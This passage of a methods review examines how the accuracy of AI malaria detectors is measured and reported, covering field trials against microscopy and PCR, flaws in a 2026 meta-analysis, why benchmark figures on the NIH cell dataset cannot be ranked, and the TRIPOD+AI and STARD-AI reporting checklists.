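There is much less evidence for two other systems. AIDMAN, which reads phone photographs of thin smears, was tested prospectively in 2023 at a hospital in Sierra Leone, with an expert microscopist as the reference standard. Faratisha and colleagues list only 64 patients for this test. Even if half of them were infected and the system found every one, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 89%. They also give the unit of analysis as "patches", so any score may describe pieces of images instead of patients.

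iMAGING combines a detector with a low-cost robotized microscope. On 54 thick-smear samples from travellers and migrants in Barcelona, it had a sensitivity of 81.3% and a specificity of 92.1% against ordinary microscopy. Those percentages imply 16 infected samples, of which it missed three.

In the table, a dash means that the account above has no result by density.

| System and place | People or samples | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity | Low densities (parasites per microlitre) |
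|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria Screener, Sudan | 85 | Expert microscopy | 100% | 51.1% | One patient below 1,000 |
| PVF-Net, Sudan | 189 | Expert microscopy | 86.9% | 78.9% | Found 4 of 8 below 1,000 |
| EasyScan GO, 11 countries | 2,152 | Expert microscopy | 91.1% | 75.6% | Found 57% below 200 |
| miLab alone, Sudan | 190 | PCR | 91.1% | 66.7% | – |
| miLab, Ethiopia and Ghana (*P. falciparum*) | 1,650 | PCR, above 200 | 94.3% | 94.0% | Found 35% between 20 and 200 |
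| miLab, Kumasi | 300 | PCR | 94.2% | 99.0% | Four of six misses below 200 |
| miLab with expert review, Madrid | 350 | PCR | 62.8% | 95.4% | – |
| iMAGING, Barcelona | 54 | Microscopy | 81.3% | 92.1% | – |

### The same device against microscopy and against PCR

Much of the difference between rows comes from the reference standard. In Madrid, Martín-Ramírez and colleagues compared the same miLab results with microscopists' readings and with PCR. Sensitivity was 92.1% against the microscopists and 62.8% against PCR. PCR found parasite DNA in 329 of the 400 samples, while the microscopists found parasites in 198 of the 390 they could read.

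PCR is so much more sensitive partly because it tests more blood. Each reaction in Madrid used DNA from about 10 microlitres, roughly 250 times what miLab scans. The microscopists also missed 90 of the 106 infections that miLab missed. When microscopy is the reference standard, miLab's negative results for those 90 people count as correct.

Specificity, by contrast, can rise when PCR replaces microscopy as the reference. Against microscopy, miLab had 18 false positives and a specificity of 89.4%. PCR found malaria in 15 of those 18 people, so most of the false positives were infections the microscopists had missed.

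Yu and colleagues found a smaller change in Sudan. PCR detected parasites in eight of the 45 people whom microscopists had judged negative, and Malaria Screener had flagged three of those eight. Its sensitivity fell from 100% against microscopy to 89.6% against PCR.

Using PCR does not by itself make studies comparable, however. PCR found only 11 more infections than the adjudicated microscopy in Kumasi (104 against 93), but about 130 more in Madrid. Kumasi's patients all had fever, while some of Madrid's had no symptoms and perhaps very few parasites. Differences between the PCR tests may also contribute. miLab's 94.2% in Kumasi and 62.8% in Madrid are therefore not evidence that it worked better in Ghana.

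The right standard depends on what the result is for. Martín-Ramírez and colleagues point out that some people with very few parasites may be ill from something else. Missing such an infection is less serious in a fever clinic than in a programme that aims to find every carrier.

The fairest way to compare a device with a microscopist is to test both against PCR on the same people. Several of the studies allow this:

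| Place and device | Device: sensitivity, specificity | Expert or routine microscopy: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Peru, Autoscope (forerunner of EasyScan GO) | 72%, 85% | 68%, 100% |
| Sudan, miLab alone | 91.1%, 66.7% | 89.3%, 100% |
| Sudan, miLab after correction | 90.2%, 96.2% | 89.3%, 100% |
| Ghana, miLab (infections above 20 per microlitre) | 74.6%, 96.3% | 64.7%, 98.5% |
| Kumasi, miLab | 94.2%, 99.0% | 85.6%, 98.0% |
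| Madrid, miLab with expert review | 62.8%, 95.4% | 62.1%, 100% |

These devices found at least as many infections as the microscopists, but everywhere except Kumasi they also raised more false alarms. Of the two routine microscopists in Kumasi, one found 87.5% of infections with no false alarms and the other found 59.6%. Whether a device is an improvement therefore depends on who would otherwise read the slides.

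### The meta-analysis of January 2026

Faratisha and colleagues combined ten studies, including most of the trials above, with a stated total of 6,754 patients. The pooled sensitivity was 89.2% (95% interval 83.7 to 93.1) and the pooled specificity was 89.7% (81.2 to 94.6).

The abstract gives different overall figures, 87.7% and 91.4%, but in the results table these cover only the nine comparisons with microscopy. They differ only slightly from the correct overall figures.

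The stated total also isn't a count of patients, because it includes the 55 slides of the WHO test set and EasyScan GO's 2,250 slides, some of which came from follow-up visits by the same people. The two Sudan studies add 189 and 190 for what seems to be the same group of patients. Faratisha and colleagues acknowledge that the studies used different units of analysis, such as slides and patches, but pooling them counts a correctly classified patch the same as a correctly diagnosed patient.

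The review was supposed to include only studies with external validation. Its text reports external validation for only seven of the ten studies, though its table marks eight. One of the two marked "unclear" is the 11-country trial of EasyScan GO, which is among the clearest external tests in this field because none of its sites supplied training slides. The review's classification is therefore a poor guide to which results would hold at a new clinic.

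The analysis cannot support its boldest claim, that AI was more accurate than both microscopy and PCR. When PCR is the reference standard, it is correct by definition, so every disagreement counts as the device's mistake. A pooled sensitivity of 90.7% against PCR means that the devices missed about 9% of the PCR-detected infections included in the analysis.

Sensitivity was higher against PCR (90.7%) than against microscopy (87.7%), but the two subgroups contain different studies, so the difference does not mean that the devices agree better with PCR. When researchers compared one device with both standards on the same people, as in Madrid and Sudan, sensitivity was lower against PCR.

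The review also equates AI with a WHO Level 2 ("advanced") microscopist, whose detection accuracy is 80 to 89%. If accuracy is the only criterion, the pooled figures do fall in or very near that band. But the WHO research standard that Das and colleagues use has a separate limit for false positives:

| Level | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90–100% | At most 2.5% |
| 2 | 80–89% | At most 5% |
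| 3 | 70–79% | At most 10% |
| 4 | Below 70% | Above 10% |

A specificity of 89.7% means a false-positive rate of 10.3%, which is Level 4, the lowest grade. EasyScan GO also reached a higher grade for sensitivity (Level 2) than for false positives (Level 4), even on the better slides. A grade for overall accuracy can hide very poor specificity. In Sudan, Malaria Screener reached Level 3, "competent", for overall accuracy, although it wrongly classified almost half of the uninfected patients as having malaria.

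WHO also grades microscopists on how well they identify species and count parasites, but the meta-analysis did not pool results for either skill. In the 11-country trial, only 23% of EasyScan GO's parasite counts were within 25% of the experts' count, which is again WHO Level 4.

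## Why figures from different studies cannot be ranked

Malaria detectors have no common test. Each team chooses its own images, share of infected cells and decision threshold, and these choices can change the accuracy reported for the same detector. WHO can grade microscopists on one scale because they all take the same kind of test. According to Delahunt and colleagues, the parasite-detection part uses 20 slides without parasites and 20 with 80 to 200 parasites per microlitre.

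### One detector, eight accuracies

Imagine a detector that classifies single cells. One infected cell in five contains a faint or early parasite, which is harder to recognise. At two thresholds the detector behaves like this:

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear parasites found | 98% | 99.5% |
| Faint or early parasites found | 70% | 88% |
| All infected cells found (sensitivity) | 92.4% | 97.2% |
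| Uninfected cells called uninfected (specificity) | 99% | 96% |

Four teams test it on different mixtures of cells and report its accuracy:

| Test | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the cells infected | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| 3% of the cells infected | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| Half infected, faint parasites left out | 98.5% | 97.8% |
| 3% infected, faint parasites left out | 99.0% | 96.1% |

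The figures for this detector range from 95.7% to 99.0%, a span of 3.3 points. That is larger than the gain from each part of MalariaNet's design, which seemed to be between 0.37 and 0.78 points, or the 0.19 points that averaging two networks added to the 2019 ensemble. A paper that reported 99.0% would appear to have beaten one that reported 95.7%, even though both used the same detector.

Which threshold gives the higher accuracy also depends on the share of infected cells in the test set. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity by 4.8 points and lowers specificity by 3 points, so it raises accuracy only if more than 38% of the cells are infected. That is true of the NIH cell dataset but not of a patient's blood.

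F1 is no more stable when the share of infected cells changes. At a threshold of 0.5, it is 0.96 when half of the cells are infected and 0.82 when 3% are. At a threshold of 0.2, it falls from 0.97 to 0.60, because at 3% more than half of the cells called positive are uninfected.

The effect of a threshold change on accuracy depends on the share of infected cells in the test set. When Dehbi and colleagues lowered the threshold of their deeper network to 0.05, its specificity fell from 98.4% to 91.6%, but its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on a test set with equal numbers of infected and uninfected cells. If 3% of the cells had been infected, with the same error rates at each threshold, accuracy would have fallen from 98.2% to 91.8%.

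They also scored three models by F2, a version of F1 that gives sensitivity more weight. At the usual threshold of 0.5, their small network came first (0.939), the average of the two networks second (0.933) and the deeper network last (0.927). After the team chose a separate threshold for each model, the order reversed, with the deeper network at 0.960 and the small one at 0.952.

A team can unintentionally leave out difficult parasites through its choice of species. Slides of *P. falciparum* mostly show small rings, so Delahunt and colleagues consider the other species much easier to detect at the same parasite density. They ask for separate results for each species.

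The choice of negatives, the examples counted as "not a parasite", also affects the AUC, even though the AUC needs no threshold. In a thick smear, the negatives can be only the objects that closely resemble parasites, any dark blob that isn't a parasite, or every other pixel in the image. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.90 against the difficult objects. Adding nine easy objects for each difficult one, all scoring below every parasite, raises the AUC to 0.99 (0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 1), even though the detector raises as many false alarms as before.

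### The same test in two populations

Per-patient results also depend on the proportion of people tested who are infected. Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity per patient. Among 10,000 people of whom 1% are infected, it detects 90 of the 100 infections and wrongly flags 990 healthy people. Its positive predictive value is 8%, so about eleven in twelve positive results are wrong. If 20% are infected, it detects 1,800 infections and wrongly flags 800 healthy people, and its positive predictive value is 69%.

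Sensitivity itself is not fixed either, because sparse infections are harder to find. Take two groups of infected people with different parasite densities (per microlitre), and apply EasyScan GO's detection rates from its 11-country trial (57%, 90% and at least 94%):

| | Below 200 | 200 to 2,000 | Above 2,000 | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly dense infections | 10% | 30% | 60% | 89% |
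| Mostly sparse infections | 60% | 30% | 10% | 71% |

A device's score could fall 18 points if it were moved from a fever clinic to a survey of people without symptoms. Delahunt and colleagues call patient-level sensitivity uninformative, and even misleading, without the parasite densities and the specificity. They add that WHO's competence levels assume the sparse infections in WHO's own slide set. A score of 85% on patients with dense infections therefore does not qualify a device for the competence level that a microscopist reaches with 85% on those slides.

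### Many cells from few patients

Published margins of error are often too narrow because they are calculated as if each cell were independent, but many of a network's mistakes tend to occur on the same few slides.

A standard formula corrects for this. With *n* cells in total, *m* cells per patient and a correlation ρ between the network's errors on cells from the same patient:

effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

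If ρ is 0, errors on one patient's cells are unrelated, and each cell counts as an independent observation. If ρ is 1, the network gets all of a patient's cells right or all of them wrong, so together they count as only one observation.

The patient-separated tests of MalariaNet each had between 3,320 and 4,719 cells from about 30 people. For a test with 4,000 cells, *m* is about 133. If the accuracy is 95.6%, treating the cells as independent gives a 95% margin of about 0.6 points either way. Hou and colleagues calculated the same margin and warned that it is too small. With an illustrative ρ of 0.05, the 4,000 cells provide only as much information as about 525 independent cells, and the margin grows to about 1.8 points.

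The published results suggest a ρ close to 0.05. When Rajaraman and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on five groups of about 40 people, its accuracy varied by 0.8 points, three times as much as it would have if the cells had been independent. That implies a ρ of about 0.06. MalariaNet's accuracy varied by 1.0 points between its three runs, which implies a ρ of about 0.07. Both estimates are rough because there were few tests and the training images also changed from one test to the next.

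Photographing more cells from the same patients adds little. With 30 patients and a ρ of 0.05, the effective sample size cannot exceed 600 (30 / 0.05), however many cells are photographed. Taking 4,000 cells from 200 patients instead of 30 would raise the effective sample size to about 2,050 and cut the margin of error to 0.9 percentage points.

A team with patient codes can calculate the margin of error without guessing ρ, the correlation between results for cells from the same patient. It can draw whole patients at random, with repeats, and recalculate the accuracy, do this a thousand times, and take the margin from the spread. Dehbi and colleagues believed that their images had no patient codes, so they treated their 4,134 cells as independent and calculated intervals of about 0.65 percentage points either way. With a ρ of 0.05 and about 21 test cells per person, the margin would be about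 0.9 points.

### Two comparison tables, row by row

Most papers on malaria detectors include a table comparing the new network with earlier ones. Rajaraman and colleagues published such a table in 2018 and concluded that ResNet-50 outperformed the earlier work on every measure. Here are the accuracies from that table, with the test details reported in the paper. "Not given" marks details missing from the paper.

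| Row | Accuracy | Images | Split | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, "cell level" | 98.6% | 27,558 cells from Chittagong | **By cell** | Cell |
| ResNet-50, "patient level" | 95.9% | The same cells | **By patient** | Cell |
| Pre-trained networks, 2017 | 98.1% | **Other thin-smear cells** | By cell | Cell |
| Network for focus stacks, 2018 | 97.7% | **Leishman stain, several focal depths, custom scanner** | Not given | Not given |
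| 16-layer network, 2017 | 97.3% | Not given; shrunk to 44 × 44 pixels | Not given | Cell |
| Deep belief network, 2017 | 96.3% | **4,100 cells** | By cell | Cell |
| Hand-designed features, 2013 | 84.0% | **"Small-scale" set** | Not given | Not given |
| Hand-designed features, 2006 | 73.0% | **Thin smears** | Not given | Not given |

Only the two ResNet-50 rows clearly share the same images. The 16-layer network may also have used cells from Chittagong, since its paper shares several authors with the 2018 paper. ResNet-50's lead of 0.5 points over the best earlier result could therefore come from easier images as well as a better network.

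The figures in some of the other columns are even less comparable. The 2013 method ties with ResNet-50 for the highest sensitivity, at 98.1%, but its specificity is 68.9%. It reached that sensitivity by flagging cells so readily that it also marked almost a third of the uninfected ones as infected.

The table also gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how well a detector's classifications match the labels on a scale from −1 to 1. ResNet-50 scores 0.972, while the focus-stack network scores only 0.731 despite having sensitivity and specificity above 97%. This combination suggests that only about 2% of the focus-stack network's test objects were parasites. With the same share of parasites, ResNet-50's coefficient would drop to about 0.83, so more than half of the gap probably comes from the different shares of parasites in the two tests.

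The table in *MalariaNet* looks safer because every row is supposed to refer to the NIH cell dataset:

| Row | Accuracy | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| "Custom CNN", 2018 | 95.9% | **Almost certainly split by patient, and not a custom network** |
| Fuhad and colleagues, 2020 | 99.2% | **1,397 suspect cells removed** |
| Vision transformer, 2022 | 95.0% | No known difference |
| Network with 7.8 million weights, 2024 | 97.6% | No known difference |
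| Network with under 400,000 weights, 2024 | 97.1% | **Possibly another task** |
| UltraLightSqueezeNet, 2025 | 96.6% | No known difference |
| MalariaNet | 97.1% | Split by cell |
| MalariaNet | 95.6% | **Split by patient** |

For the first row, Hou and colleagues cite a review article and describe a custom network with about a million weights. In the 2018 experiments, however, the 95.9% came from ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two large ready-made networks, and the team's custom network reached at most 94.0%. The title of the paper behind the fifth row mentions parasite types and life-cycle stages, so its 97.1% may not be the accuracy for separating infected cells from uninfected ones.

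Hou and colleagues write that patient-separated results for the earlier networks are unavailable, but the first row of their table is such a result if it is what it seems to be. The fair comparison would then be between 95.6% for MalariaNet and 95.9% for ResNet-50, a difference far smaller than the margin on either figure. Nearly matching ResNet-50 is a good result for a network of 21,000 weights, and this comparison is more useful than the one between 97.1% and 99.2%.

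Reviews repeat the problem on a larger scale. *Deep learning applications in parasite microscopy* (Maniraj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) lists 118 studies in one table. In 29 entries, the 27,558 cells are the only images, and the accuracies range from 89.0% to 99.96%. Fourteen of these accuracies are within 1.8 points of 95.6%, and 1.8 points is the margin calculated above for 30 patients. One of the fourteen is the patient-separated 95.9% from 2018, which the table does not distinguish from the others. The next row gives the 99.51% that the same laboratory reported a year later.

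The table also does not show that its entries use different versions of the dataset. Five entries use a cleaned copy with 26,159 or 26,161 cells, and all five have accuracies of at least 99.2%. The 29 entries that use the full dataset have a median accuracy of 96.8%, and only five of them reach 99.2%. The gap seems more likely to exist because the cleaned copies are easier to classify than because the teams that used them built better networks.

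Even the species label varies among the table's entries for the same 27,558 cells. Seventeen entries give it as *Plasmodium* in general, 11 as *P. falciparum*, and one as *P. falciparum* and *P. vivax*, although all the cells come from the same *P. falciparum* patients and healthy people.

Studies also measure accuracy over different units, such as image patches or patients. An entry with 96.89% accuracy on 2,967 thick-smear images matches the Malaria Screener app's result for small patches. A reader would rank it far above another entry with a patient-level accuracy of 79.4%, even though the app classified only 78.0% of patients correctly. Maniraj and colleagues warn that the differences between studies rule out a direct comparison, but readers tend to look for the highest number in a table.

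### What a fixed benchmark can rank

Testing networks on one public collection is still useful. Anyone can download the NIH cell dataset and train a small network on it with little computing power, and every team gets the same cells. A team that trains several networks in the same way and tests them on cells from the same people removes most of the differences that prevent the figures in the tables above from being ranked.

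Testing networks on the same cells also makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult slide lowers every network's score. Suppose two networks each classify about 95.6% of 4,000 cells correctly, and that on 3% of the cells one is right and the other wrong. If the cells are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 0.5 percentage points. It would be about 0.9 points if each network were tested on a different set of 4,000 cells.

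A team can calculate this margin only if it has saved each network's prediction for each cell. Dehbi and colleagues kept only the totals for their three models, so they rightly did not claim that any was significantly better than the others.

The NIH cell dataset has no standard test set, so each team draws its own from the same images. A published list of test patients would solve this with little effort. Teams could still try many designs and publish the one that happened to score best, which is easier to do by accident when dozens of papers use the same cells.

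A ranking on clean images from one hospital may also say little about harder conditions. Hou and colleagues tested the same eight networks on clean images and on heavily damaged ones, with patients kept apart in both cases:

| Network | Rank on clean images | Rank on damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1 | 5 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 2 | 6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 | 3 |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 4 | 8 |
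| ResNet-18 | 5 | 1 |
| Tiny-MobileNetV2 | 6 | 4 |
| MalariaNet | 7 | 2 |
| SingleStream | 8 | 7 |

The ranking of models by score on clean images and the ranking by loss from image damage have a correlation of −0.12, close to zero. Both rankings are uncertain, since the scores on clean images differ by only 1.4 points and the losses from damage varied by 5 to 9 points between runs. Even so, a clinic with a poor microscope would have no reason to choose the model that scored highest on clean images.

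Images of single cells or a few microscope fields also cover too little blood to show whether a detector meets a clinic's needs. Delahunt and colleagues calculate that a test must cover at least 0.05 microlitres per patient, or about 250,000 red cells, to detect 100 parasites per microlitre. The NIH field images show about 1,000 red cells per person. In a sample that small, one false alarm corresponds to 5,000 parasites per microlitre, fifty times the density the detector is supposed to find. A team can use these images to rule out a bad network, but not to show that a network is ready for patients.

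### What the reporting standards ask for

Two general checklists now cover papers of this kind. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 main items for studies that develop or test a prediction model. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items in an older checklist for diagnostic tests.

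TRIPOD+AI defines test data as data with no participants in common with the training data, which rules out splitting cells at random between the two. Under this guideline, authors should explain how they chose any threshold, what they did about unequal classes, and how the training and test data differ. They should also report confidence intervals and any differences in performance they examined between hospitals.

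*The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers who labelled the data and with what experience, which devices captured the images, whether the authors fixed the threshold in advance, and how severe the patients' disease was, which for malaria would include parasite density. Two further items would have prevented much of the confusion in the tables above: a statement of whether the data contain the mix of cases that the intended users would see, and the full table of correct and incorrect classifications. With that table, a reader can recalculate accuracy or precision for any other share of infected cells.

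Both checklists cover what authors should report, and Collins and colleagues state that theirs does not prescribe how to build or test a model. Two papers could follow both checklists fully and still have results that can't be compared, but readers would be able to see why.

The measures that Delahunt and colleagues propose go further, because they would put different detectors on one scale. For each healthy person, a team counts the false alarms per microlitre of blood. For each infected person, it calculates the share of parasites found. A rough formula then combines the two:

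limit of detection = 3.3 × standard deviation of false alarms between people / average share of parasites found

The 3.3 is the sum of two margins of 1.65. For 95% of healthy people to test negative, the threshold for a positive diagnosis must be 1.65 standard deviations above the average number of false alarms. An infected person's slide may have unusually few false alarms, 1.65 standard deviations below the average, so the parasites found on it must make up the full 3.3 standard deviations to reach the threshold. The average number of false alarms cancels out because both margins are measured from it.

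Suppose detector A finds 95% of parasites, and its false alarms vary by 200 per microlitre between people. Detector B finds 80%, and its false alarms vary by 20 per microlitre. A's detection limit is then about 695 parasites per microlitre, and B's is about 83. Ranking the detectors by the share of parasites found would put A first, though only B meets the clinical requirement of about 100 parasites per microlitre.

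The formula assumes that false alarms follow a bell curve. Delahunt and colleagues say that this is often untrue because a few dirty slides cause most false alarms, and they give an adjusted version for such cases. They describe the basic estimate as slightly optimistic. It is still a better basis for comparison than cell accuracy, and a team can calculate it without collecting many sparse infections, which are hard to obtain.

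Nobody seems to have audited how often malaria papers follow either checklist. The review of 118 studies did not appraise their quality, and its search ended before STARD-AI appeared in September 2025. The closest substitute is the 2026 meta-analysis by Faratisha and colleagues, which found that four of ten patient studies did not report whether the people running the AI test knew the correct diagnosis. Those ten are among the most clinical studies in the field, so papers on single cells probably report less. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) checked abstracts against an earlier STARD list, and someone could do the same for malaria papers.

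### Before comparing two figures

A reader needs these facts about both studies:

- whether the figure counts cells, microscope views or patients
- which images the team used, in which version, and which cases it left out
- how many patients the test images came from, and whether any of them also supplied training images
- whether the hospital, stain and microscope were new to the detector
- what share of the test cases was infected, with which species and at what parasite densities
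- the decision threshold, and which images the team used to choose it
- the reference standard
- the margin of error, calculated from patients and not from cells
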